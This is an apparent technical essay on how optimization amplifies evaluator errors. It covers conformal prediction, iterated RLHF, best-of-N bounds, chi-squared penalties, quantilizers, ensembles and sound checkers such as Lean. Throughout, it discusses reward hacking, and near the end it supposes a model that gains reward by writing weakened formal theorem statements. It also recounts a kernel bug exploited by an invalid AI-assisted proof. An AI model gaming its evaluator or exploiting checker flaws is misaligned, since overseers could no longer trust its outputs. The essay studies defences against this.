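In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this situation feedback covariate shift. They studied protein design, where researchers measure some proteins, train a model to predict a property such as brightness, and use the model to propose better proteins. The new proteins depend on the training data through the model, but the relation between a protein and its brightness doesn't change. In one set of experiments, the team drew new proteins with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). This is the KL-penalized optimum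 from earlier, with a uniform starting distribution and β = 1/λ.

### Conformal prediction under feedback

Fannjiang and colleagues used conformal prediction rather than trying to make every prediction accurate. This method puts an interval around each prediction and guarantees how often the intervals contain the true value.

In its simplest form, a developer labels 1,000 outputs that weren't used to train the evaluator and records how far each score was from the true value. If 90% of the errors are at most q, the interval S ± q will contain the true value of a new ordinary output about 90% of the time. For outputs from a new policy, the developer weights each labelled error by w, that output's density ratio.

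The new output also gets a weight, and because its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinitely large. If the new output has more than 10% of the total weight, the 90% interval becomes infinite. With 1,000 labels, this typically happens when optimization makes an output more than about 111 times as likely. Best-of-16 would stay well below that limit. In the reinforcement-learning example where 96% of answers became worthless, those answers were about 957 times as likely as before, so they would almost always get an infinite interval. This would show that the labels provided too little information about those answers, but not that the answers were worthless.

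This simple method works under feedback only if the developer keeps the calibration labels separate from the training labels. The evaluator is then fixed before calibration begins, so feedback shift reduces to an ordinary shift. When labels are too scarce to split, Fannjiang and colleagues use all of them for both purposes. For each possible true value of the new protein, their method adds that value to the data, leaves out one training example at a time, retrains the model, and calculates how likely the retrained model would have been to propose the omitted example. It uses these likelihoods to set the weights. For some simple models, this takes only one more training run than there are examples.

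They tested this version on a set of 8,192 fluorescent proteins with known brightness, using 96 to 384 training examples. The 90% intervals contained the true value between about 90% and 92.4% of the time. The intervals widened as optimization became stronger. With 96 examples and λ = 4 or more, many covered the whole range of brightness in the data.

The intervals could also show when to stop increasing λ. For red fluorescence, the predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but beyond λ = 2, a new protein's interval became less likely to lie entirely above the brightness of one of the natural proteins. In another experiment, on virus shells for gene therapy, interval widths barely changed from λ = 1 to λ = 4, but at λ = 7 more than 17% of designs had infinite intervals.

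The 90% guarantee is an average over repeated experiments, so it doesn't mean that the interval for each protein, or each kind of protein, has a 90% chance of containing the true value. It also applies only to a design procedure chosen in advance. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using the intervals to choose λ, but *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this choice makes the procedure depend further on the data and removes the guarantee. Because of the optimizer's curse, the developer tends to pick a policy whose risk the data understate.

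*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory to many rounds, where each round's inputs can depend on all the earlier data. Prinster and colleagues then give a method for choosing a policy. It starts with labelled outputs from a policy that the developer already knows is safe enough, and a limit on how often the new policy may break some rule. The method mixes the safe policy with an optimized one by capping the density ratio between them. It starts with a low cap and raises it step by step, using the reweighted labels to estimate the violation rate. It stops before the estimate, plus a margin for uncertainty, exceeds the limit.

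The method needs true labels for violations but doesn't need an accurate evaluator, since a bad evaluator only makes the optimized policy less useful. The guarantee covers the average violation rate and assumes the environment doesn't change. In tests on designing biological molecules, moderate limits on risk even improved the results, because the optimizer wasted fewer trials on molecules that couldn't work.

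### Relabelling the optimizer's own outputs

Another way to handle feedback is to label outputs from the newly trained policy, update the evaluator, and train again, as Bai and colleagues did roughly weekly. The new labels give much less information about the next policy than about the one whose outputs were labeled, because the next policy will be trained against the updated evaluator.

Suppose the company labels answers from the policy that always adds a citation, finds that 66% are correct, and lowers the score for cited answers to 0.66. Uncited answers still score 0.70, so the next policy stops citing anything and gets 70% right. The judge is now calibrated on everything this policy produces, so further relabelling would leave accuracy at 70%, below the 80% the company started with.

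The judge meets the predictive standard on the final policy's answers but fails the no-harm standard, which is possible because it is no longer calibrated on the starting policy. It would now score that policy's answers 0.68 on average. Combining the old and new labels wouldn't be enough if the judge still scored answers only by whether they had a citation. With 1,000 labels from each policy, it would score cited answers 0.74, and training would return to adding citations to everything. The company can fix this only if the judge learns to distinguish relevant citations from irrelevant ones. It would then score answers with relevant citations 0.91 and those with irrelevant ones 0.41, and strong optimization would make 91% of answers correct.

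The number of labels needed depends on how far the policy moves between rounds. Here, an error means that the judge gives full marks to a worthless answer. If experts check n random answers from the current policy and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. If the next policy makes no answer more than M times as likely, its error rate is below 3M/n with the same confidence. The table shows how many labels are needed to keep the error rate below 2% while letting some answers become about 1,000 times as likely overall.

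| Largest density ratio per round | Rounds | Labels per round | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| 32 | 2 | 4,800 | 9,600 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,500 | 4,500 |

Small steps need far fewer labels because an error missed in one round becomes common enough to show up in the next sample. The calculation assumes the experts find no errors. If they find some, the company has to correct the judge and check it again with new labels. The company also has to enforce the limit on the density ratio, which an ordinary training run doesn't do.

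### Experiments with repeated relabelling

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of relabelling and retraining. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human labellers, and its scores counted as true value. In each round, it compared pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on these comparisons and a new policy against the smaller model.

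Relabelling reduced overoptimization. In the first round, true value collapsed when training went beyond a KL of about 200 nats, falling below zero on the gold model's scale. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the original model stayed above zero even at high KL. The gap between the small reward model's scores and the true values narrowed, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained with every method the researchers tried.

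Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of that advantage comes from having more data. But reward models trained only on the latest round's labels also did much better than the first reward model, with the same number of instructions, so it matters which policy the labels come from. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well than combining their data, although taking the lowest of their scores did almost as well by the fourth round when the reward models were larger.

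The starting point for each new policy also mattered, and going back to the original model every time was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true value stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety in its outputs. A developer who relabels after a failure may therefore need to discard the policy as well as correct the evaluator. The models were very small, with 410 million parameters for the policy and 70 or 160 million for the reward models, so the best number of rounds could differ for current systems.

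Some of the benefit may be available without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that after the first policy update, the standard method no longer fits the reward model correctly for the current policy, even with unlimited data from the original policy. Because a reward model has limited capacity, the version that best fits the old outputs may not best fit the new ones. Retraining after every update would take too much compute, so the paper's method corrects the reward model periodically, using the existing data. In the paper's experiments, this led to a higher final reward than standard training, which stopped improving early.

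Reweighting can't supply information that the old labels lack. In the example where worthless answers grew from 0.1% to 96% of the total, a set of 1,000 original labels would include about one of them. The whole correction would depend on that one label, and if the sample contained none, reweighting would miss the problem.

### When labellers make mistakes

Write L for the label that a person or a stronger model gives an output. Relabelling calibrates the evaluator to L. Even if it succeeds perfectly, so that the average score equals the average label, the remaining error is

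E_π[S] − E_π[V] = E_π[L − V].

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are wrong but look right to the company's experts. On ordinary answers, this raises the average label by only 0.01. But fresh labels would teach the judge to score these answers highly, and if the judge can distinguish them from answers whose faults the experts sometimes notice, training the chatbot can make them much more common. In the extreme case, every answer is wrong but labeled correct. The residual test would not detect the errors because it uses the same labels, and more labels from the same experts would not reveal them either.

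The labeller then becomes the evaluator that the optimizer exploits, so the earlier points about rare errors apply to it too. Wolf and colleagues could not observe this problem because their simulated labeller was right by definition. Bukharin and colleagues found signs of it when their automatic judge missed most of the successful attacks that people recognized.

Adding a second expert helps little if both miss an error for the same reason, as with panels of similar judges. If the answer leaves out evidence that both experts need, the company would learn more by giving one of them that evidence, for example by sharing the calculations behind a report or letting the expert run the code.

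## Limits on the optimizer

A developer who can't make an evaluator more accurate can instead optimize less strongly against it. The safe amount of optimization depends on the size of the evaluator's errors, because those errors do little harm as long as selection can't make them common.

### How optimization magnifies error

The average error on a new policy's outputs is E₀[w × |S − V|], where w is the density ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product,

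average error after optimization ≤ √(D × mean squared error on ordinary outputs),

where D is the average density ratio over the new policy's outputs. D is 1 if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that used to be rare. For best-of-N without ties, D = N²/(2N − 1), which is about N/2 when N is large.

Suppose a judge's scores for each question are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its root-mean-square error is 0.05. In the table, the guaranteed gain in true value is the rise in average score, minus the upper bound on the error after selection, minus 0.05 for error that may already affect the starting average.

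| N | D | Limit on average error | Average score | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 13 | 6.8 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 32 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.71 | 1.00 | none |
| 800 | 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |

The guaranteed gain is largest at about N = 13 and disappears just above N = 150. At N = 800 the limit reaches 1, so it rules out nothing. A simpler version of the inequality uses the largest density ratio, N, instead of the average, and its limit reaches 1 at N = 400.

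The actual error may be much smaller than the limit. If the judge is wrong by exactly 0.05 on every answer, its average error stays at 0.05 under any optimizer. But a judge that is right about 399 answers in 400, and gives full marks to the other one, which is worthless, has the same root-mean-square error. At N = 400, best-of-N would select a worthless answer 63% of the time, making the average error about 0.63, close to the limit of 0.71.

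Good calibration alone isn't enough to guarantee a small error under optimization. The chatbot's judge in the first example had a calibration error of only 0.022, but its mean squared error was 0.202, so the guarantee no longer holds by N = 10. The developer can get a stronger guarantee if they know the judge's calibration within each prompt and the optimizer reweights by score alone. The inequality then uses only the gap between each score and the average true value at that score. For the chatbot's judge, the root-mean-square gap is 0.053, which limits the error at N = 16 to 0.15, and the actual error was about 0.10.

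Mean squared error has one advantage over calibration error, which is that its overestimates on one question can't cancel underestimates on another. For best-of-N, the developer can therefore safely pool answers to different questions when measuring mean squared error.

### Why best-of-N falls short

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close best-of-N can come to a better policy that the developer would like to match. Let D* be that policy's average density ratio and ε the evaluator's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers to the prompt. If true value lies between 0 and 1 and N is large enough, the shortfall in true value is at most a constant times

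D* × log(1/ε) / N + ε × √N.

The first term falls as N grows, because more draws make the sample more likely to contain an answer as good as the better policy's. The second term grows because more draws also produce more answers that the evaluator misjudges. The table shows this trade-off for D* = 10 and ε = 0.01, leaving out the constant and the logarithm.

| N | Too few good answers | Evaluator's errors | Total |
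|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Huang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any N above a small minimum, there are problems on which best-of-N loses about ε × √N, up to logarithmic factors. In these problems, as in the faulty-slice example, the evaluator overrates answers so rare that they appear only in large samples.

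With the best choice of N, the guaranteed shortfall of best-of-N is proportional to ε^(2/3), and the researchers show that best-of-N can't do better in general. The best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. Making the evaluator's errors 1,000 times smaller would cut the guaranteed shortfall by a factor of 1,000 with the best method, but only by a factor of about 100 with best-of-N.

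A large N helps find good answers, but keeping N small is the only protection against the evaluator's errors.

### A penalty on the average density ratio

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. It aims for the policy that maximizes

average score − β × (D − 1)/2.

The quantity (D − 1)/2 is a form of the chi-squared divergence, so this penalty directly limits the D in the error inequality. Under the best policy, each output's density ratio is

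w(y) = (S(y) − λ)/β if the score is above λ, and 0 otherwise,

where λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The method approximates this policy without any training:

1. Draw N answers from the starting policy and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the cutoff λ at which the average of w over the sample is 1.
3. Calculate M, the density ratio that an answer with the highest possible score would have.
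4. Go through a second sample of N answers one at a time, accepting each with probability w/M, and deliver the first accepted answer.
5. If the method accepts none of them, deliver one more random answer.

A larger N now only makes the approximation more accurate. Once N is large enough, the shortfall is at most a constant times

ε × √D* + β × D* + ε²/β,

which doesn't depend on N. True value can still fall somewhat as N grows, but not below the level that this limit guarantees.

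The best value of β is ε/√D*, so the developer has to estimate the evaluator's error to choose it. If the estimate is ten times too low, the last term and the guarantee both become about ten times worse. This mistake is easy to make when errors are rare. For the judge that is badly wrong about one answer in 400, a random sample of 1,000 labelled answers has an 8% chance of containing no errors.

In the experiments, several small language models answered mathematics and science questions, with about 20,000 answers to each question. The researchers compared best-of-8,192 with their method at its best β. They used the same sample for the cutoff and the selection, and fell back on best-of-N if the method accepted no answer. The table shows the relative change in accuracy compared with a random answer on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), for the weakest of the four reward models (OASST)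 and the largest (ArmoRM).

| Model | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, chi-squared | ArmoRM, best-of-N | ArmoRM, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3 Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral 7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama 3 3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With the weak reward model, the penalty turned every loss into a gain, although two of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. With the strong reward model, the penalty made every result worse, Mistral's by a lot and the others slightly. Many of the differences on the other two benchmarks were within the margin of error.

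Best-of-N with a well-chosen N did about as well as the new method. Huang and colleagues expected this for questions with right and wrong answers. The ideal policy for such questions makes every correct answer more likely by the same factor, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal in that case. The new method's main practical benefit in these tests was therefore protection against choosing too large an N.

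### KL and chi-squared penalties

A KL penalty limits the average logarithm of the density ratio, which can stay small while the average ratio becomes very large. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed scores, increasing the frequency of scores above 10,000 to one in every 10,000 outputs added only 0.002 nats of KL. The average density ratio of the resulting policy is about 10,000, so a chi-squared penalty would be large for the same change.

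The two penalties also differ when scores stay between 0 and 1. The next table applies both penalties to two earlier examples. In the first, a judge gives 1.0 to the worthless 0.1% of answers and 0.5 to all others. In the second, an exactly calibrated judge gives 0.2 to 50% of answers, 0.5 to 30% and 0.8 to 20%.

| β | Worthless answers, KL | Worthless answers, chi-squared | Share correct with calibrated judge, KL | Share correct with calibrated judge, chi-squared |
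|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 68% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.6% | 78% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 1.1% | 80% | 80% |

At β = 0.05, both penalties let the policy take full advantage of the calibrated judge, whose best answers are common. But only the chi-squared penalty keeps the rare worthless answers rare, because it lets no output become more than 1 + 1/β times as likely, which is 21 times here. Under a KL penalty of the same strength, the factor could in principle approach e²⁰, or about 485 million.

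The chi-squared penalty would limit rare excellent answers in the same way. If the 0.1% of answers that scored 1.0 were excellent instead of worthless, their share would still rise only to 1.1%.

The number of draws that the accept-or-reject method needs also depends on the penalty, growing roughly with 1/β under the chi-squared penalty but with exp(1/β) under the KL penalty. Earlier work by some of the same researchers used a chi-squared penalty during training, where applying the penalty doesn't require fresh draws.

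### Quantilizers

A simpler way to limit the density ratio is to pick at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of ordinary outputs. Jessica Taylor proposed this method, called quantilization, in a 2016 workshop paper. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, presents it as a compromise between imitating people and maximizing a score. Taylor originally proposed it for AI agents choosing among actions, where the ordinary outputs are actions a person might take.

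A q-quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely. If c is any kind of harm that is never negative, then

average harm after selection ≤ (average harm of ordinary outputs) / q.

The developer doesn't need to know what the harm is or which outputs cause it. If 0.1% of outputs are faulty, at most 10% of the outputs selected by a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will be faulty, whatever scores they receive.

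Taylor proved that no other rule with this protection achieves a higher average score than a quantilizer. The protection has to hold even if a single output causes all the harm, so a rule can't multiply any output's probability by more than 1/q. A quantilizer gets the highest average score possible within that limit by multiplying the probabilities of the highest-scoring outputs by exactly 1/q and dropping the rest.

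A quantilizer is also easy to build for a language model. To use q = 0.01, a developer could generate 1,000 answers and pick one of the top ten at random. The best-of-N section's rule of drawing from the top 1/M of scores is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The table applies quantilizers to the earlier example, in which 0.1% of answers are worthless but get perfect scores.

| q | Faulty answers selected | Average true value | Average true value without the fault |
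|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.045 | 2.2% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 | 0.9995 |

Quantilization lowers performance only slightly here because good answers are common. The loss is much larger on hard problems. If only one answer in 1,000 solves a problem and the evaluator recognizes it perfectly, best-of-5,000 finds a solution more than 99% of the time, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so only 10% of the time.

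The limit on harm is useful only if ordinary outputs cause very little harm. If they fail 5% of the time, setting q to 0.01 gives no protection. MIRI notes that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of ordinary outputs and do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

Quantilizers also do badly over repeated decisions. An agent that makes three choices, each with q = 0.1, can make a particular combination of choices 1,000 times as likely as before. If the harms of the separate choices add up, the total grows by at most a factor of ten. But if the harm comes from the combination, such as three edits to a program that together open a security hole, it can grow by a factor of 1,000.

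*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows why a small average error isn't enough to guarantee a good result. Let k be the average of S − V over ordinary outputs. If the evaluator never underrates an output, the true value after quantilization is at least the average score minus k/q. If it can underrate outputs by up to c, the guaranteed value falls by another c × (1 − q)/q. With q = 0.1 and c = 1, this further reduction is 9, although the scale only runs from 0 to 1.

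A calibrated evaluator has k = 0, but its underestimates may just be offsetting its overestimates. The developer should instead measure the average overestimate, counting every underestimate as zero. That quantity is never negative, so quantilization multiplies it by at most 1/q.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. Each task had a flawed score. The robot's score, for example, measured how far it leaned forward, but the true value of its behavior depended on staying up and moving forward. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of human demonstrations.

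In all three tasks, the quantilizers achieved higher true value than an agent trained to maximize the flawed score. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. Lack of data may partly explain the worse results, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is only about four games.

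### Tuning the strength with labelled outcomes

A developer who has true values for some outputs can use them to choose directly how strongly to optimize. HedgeTune, the algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, does this for best-of-N and its randomized version, soft selection. It replaces each score with its quantile, estimates the true value at each quantile, and searches for the strength at which true value stops rising.

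For soft selection, this is the point where

Cov(true value, quantile) = 0,

calculated over the outputs that the rule currently selects. While the covariance is positive, higher-scoring outputs among those selected are still better on average, so stronger selection helps. Once it turns negative, stronger selection hurts.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on small reward models they had trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. They used a larger reward model's scores as the true values. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When true value rose and then fell with N, tuned soft selection reached the peak and stayed there. When a reward model was misleading from the start, the best selection strength was zero, which means choosing an answer at random.

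A developer can use HedgeTune without knowing the size of the evaluator's error, but needs labels in the score range where selection will concentrate. A random sample of 1,000 labelled answers contains only about ten from the top 1% of scores, which supply nearly half of the selected answers at N = 64. The curve of true value can also have more than one peak, so estimating the whole curve is safer. The audit-based cap on N works on the same principle. In the robot study, the best strength of soft selection depended on the fault.

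The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers (one plus a Poisson-distributed number) and keeps the highest-scoring one. When the scores are quantiles, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the ideal KL-penalized policy with the same average score.

Using quantiles makes the KL penalty much safer. At β = 0.05, no output can become more than about 20 times as likely. In the example where the worthless 0.1% of answers grew to 96%, they would reach only about 2% if the developer broke ties among the other answers at random. But quantiles discard the size of score differences, so training favors the top answers just as strongly when they are barely better than the rest as when they are much better.

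### Marking down unfamiliar outputs

The methods so far treat all rare, high-scoring outputs alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of outputs that look unfamiliar to the reward model. They first record the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers, and train a small second network to predict those activations. The second network should predict well on familiar answers and badly on unfamiliar ones. Best-of-N then uses the adjusted score

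S − λ × (prediction error),

where λ here sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers call this method caution. It responds to Demski's point that a calibrated system may not recognize unfamiliar cases, by adding a separate way to detect them.

They tested caution with the weak OASST reward model and answers from Llama 3.2 3B, and trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table shows accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

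| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model and familiarity | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K. It helped less on the harder MATH-500 problems and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, where accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. On those two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer would have worked better. These results therefore come from an unusually poor evaluator, and caution could help less with a better one.

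Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution near the top of 1,000 candidates, while caution ranked it 996th. The researchers suggest that caution lowered its rank because the solution lacked the required answer format.

The design of the second network matters too. The best final accuracy on GSM8K was 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's activations and 74.9% when it predicted those of a random network. A larger second network predicted the reward model's activations more accurately but selected worse answers, probably because it also predicted unfamiliar activations well.

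Training Caution's second network takes only ordinary prompts and answers, but a developer would need some labelled outcomes to choose λ well. Yu and colleagues prove that Caution beats best-of-N in a simplified linear model, but there is no general guarantee. Caution can't correct errors on familiar outputs. The judge that preferred answers without caveats, for example, was wrong about some of the chatbot's most common answers. Caution can also reject an excellent answer for being unusual.

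### Ensembles and shared errors

Combining several evaluators in an ensemble removes only errors that they don't share, so the benefit depends on how much their errors overlap.

Suppose two judges are accurate except that each gives a perfect score to some worthless answers, which make up 0.1% of all answers. A company generates 1,000 answers, rates each by the lower of its two scores, and picks the one with the highest rating.

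| Overlap between the judges' errors | Answers that fool both | Worthless answers selected |
|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 39% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |

Even a 10% overlap in errors makes the result about 100 times worse than it would be if the errors were independent. With the ensemble, the company can still draw ten times as many answers for the same risk, though it has to run two judges. In the error inequality, the ensemble reduces the mean squared error by a factor of ten.

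Agreement between the judges can't reveal the errors they share, so the company has to check some of the answers that both score highly, either with human reviewers or against evidence the judges didn't have.

Shared errors affect the other methods differently. HedgeTune relies on labels, which Khalaf and colleagues suggest could come from a language-model judge or a larger reward model. If that labeller makes the same mistakes as the evaluator, it will rate the highest-scoring answers as good, and HedgeTune will choose too strong a setting. Caution can still lower the score of an answer that every judge overrates, as long as the answer looks unfamiliar.

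A quantilizer limits how common a fault can become among selected answers, even if no judge or expert can recognize it. With q = 0.1, a fault in 0.1% of ordinary answers can affect at most 1% of selected answers. But the company would have to choose q without knowing how common the fault is, and labels from experts who miss it would make a much smaller q seem safe.

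## Checkers that do not accept wrong answers

Limits on search keep an evaluator's rare mistakes from becoming common. If an evaluator never accepts a wrong answer, more search cannot make such mistakes more common, so a developer can search as hard as they like.

A checker is an evaluator that either accepts an output or rejects it. It is sound if

V(y) = 1 for every output y that the checker accepts.

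Calibration describes an average over ordinary outputs, while a sound checker rejects every wrong answer, regardless of where it comes from. It still does so under a new policy, across a million samples, or when a person writes deceptive answers. In terms of the density ratio, optimization multiplies a false acceptance rate of zero, so the rate stays at zero.

Every accepted answer is right, and some rejected answers may be right too. So for any policy π,

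average true value under π ≥ share of π's outputs that the checker accepts.

If training raises the acceptance rate to 80%, at least 80% of the answers are right, however the training worked. At lower acceptance rates, training can still reduce the share of right answers. A model that starts with 50% of its answers right and 10% accepted could end with 30% right and 30% accepted, if it stopped giving correct answers that the checker couldn't recognize. A company that delivers only accepted answers avoids this problem.

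A sound checker can be badly calibrated. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are right, and a checker accepts one in five of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. If acceptance counts as a score of 1 and rejection as 0, the calibration error is 0.40, because four in nine of the rejected answers are right. But best-of-16 with this checker selects a right answer about 90% of the time, and that rises toward 100% as N grows. The judge with the faulty slice had a calibration error of 0.001, yet almost all the answers it selected at N = 5,000 were worthless.

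### Two kinds of error

Suppose a solver is right 1% of the time, and a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. The developer draws answers until the checker accepts one. Out of 10,000 answers, the checker would accept all 100 right ones and about 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong. Drawing more answers doesn't help, because if the draws are independent, an answer accepted on the 500th draw is no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first.

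In general, if the solver is right with probability r, and the checker accepts a share c of right answers and a share f of wrong ones,

odds that an accepted answer is right = [r / (1 − r)] × (c / f).

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average draws needed | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 50% | 1% | 67 | 34% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 91 | 91% |
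| 100% | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 10% | 0 | 1,000 | 100% |

When a checker is sound, rejecting good answers only wastes effort. But if it accepts some wrong answers, rejecting good ones also increases the share of accepted answers that are wrong, as the second row shows.

The checker in the first row classifies 99% of the solver's answers correctly. It would also be exactly calibrated if it scored accepted answers 0.50 and rejected ones 0. It would stay calibrated after selection, but half of the delivered answers would be wrong. Training could increase that share if wrong answers that the checker accepts are easier to produce than right ones.

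### Resampling with imperfect tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this problem in programming. Their checker was the small set of tests supplied with each task, and they counted a solution as correct if it also passed a much larger set. On 70 of the 150 tasks they used from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, over 10% of the solutions that passed the small set were wrong. Weaker models produced such solutions at higher rates. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

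The researchers then gave each correct solution a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong solution that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even though the attempts themselves were not penalized.

In these experiments, solutions accepted on later attempts were less reliable than those accepted early. Models usually solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks that remain are mostly hard ones. A simple model in the paper uses figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and the rest as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct solution and 25% of wrong ones. These figures give:

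| Attempt on which a solution passes | Share correct |
|---|---|
| First | 84% |
| Second | 58% |
| Third | 42% |
| Much later | 37% |

If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts. These models are old, and current ones would solve most of the tasks on the first attempt, but the same calculation applies to any task hard enough that correct solutions are rare.

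### What a proof checker checks

Machine-checked mathematics comes closest to full soundness. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. It turns each proof into a detailed formal object and passes that object to a small program called the kernel, which accepts it only if every step follows the rules of logic. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* page explains that soundness therefore doesn't depend on the programs that helped build the proof.

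On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version of the proof followed the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Because Lean checks every step of a proof, it doesn't matter how many failed attempts came first, or whether training had taught the models to write persuasive arguments.

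People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake would do little harm, because a sound checker accepts no proof of a false statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier would be worse. If the statement covered only exponents divisible by 4, a 17th-century argument would prove it, and Lean would correctly accept the proof. A model that wrote its own formal statements and earned a reward for each accepted proof would benefit from such mistakes.

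The safest approach is for people to settle the theorem statement before the search starts. Comparator, a tool described on Lean's package index, Reservoir, supports this by keeping the challenge and the solution in separate files. It checks that the solution proves the theorem stated in the challenge, using only permitted axioms.

Checking the statement can itself be a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem famous for its long proof. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since many mistakes would have made it false.

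Lean code may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space with the same overall shape as the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI's six papers on the result also make broader claims, including that infinitely many such spaces exist.

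A Lean proof of a theorem doesn't show that the written proof is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. It reports that the two arguments do not match. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a reader can't rely on it to show that the written argument is correct.

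### Bugs in the checker

Sound rules also need a program that applies them correctly. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel failed to check part of one unusual kind of definition. This allowed a proof to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Nanoda made this check but had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. The release notes from Lean (2026) add that the kernel bug could also defeat Comparator.

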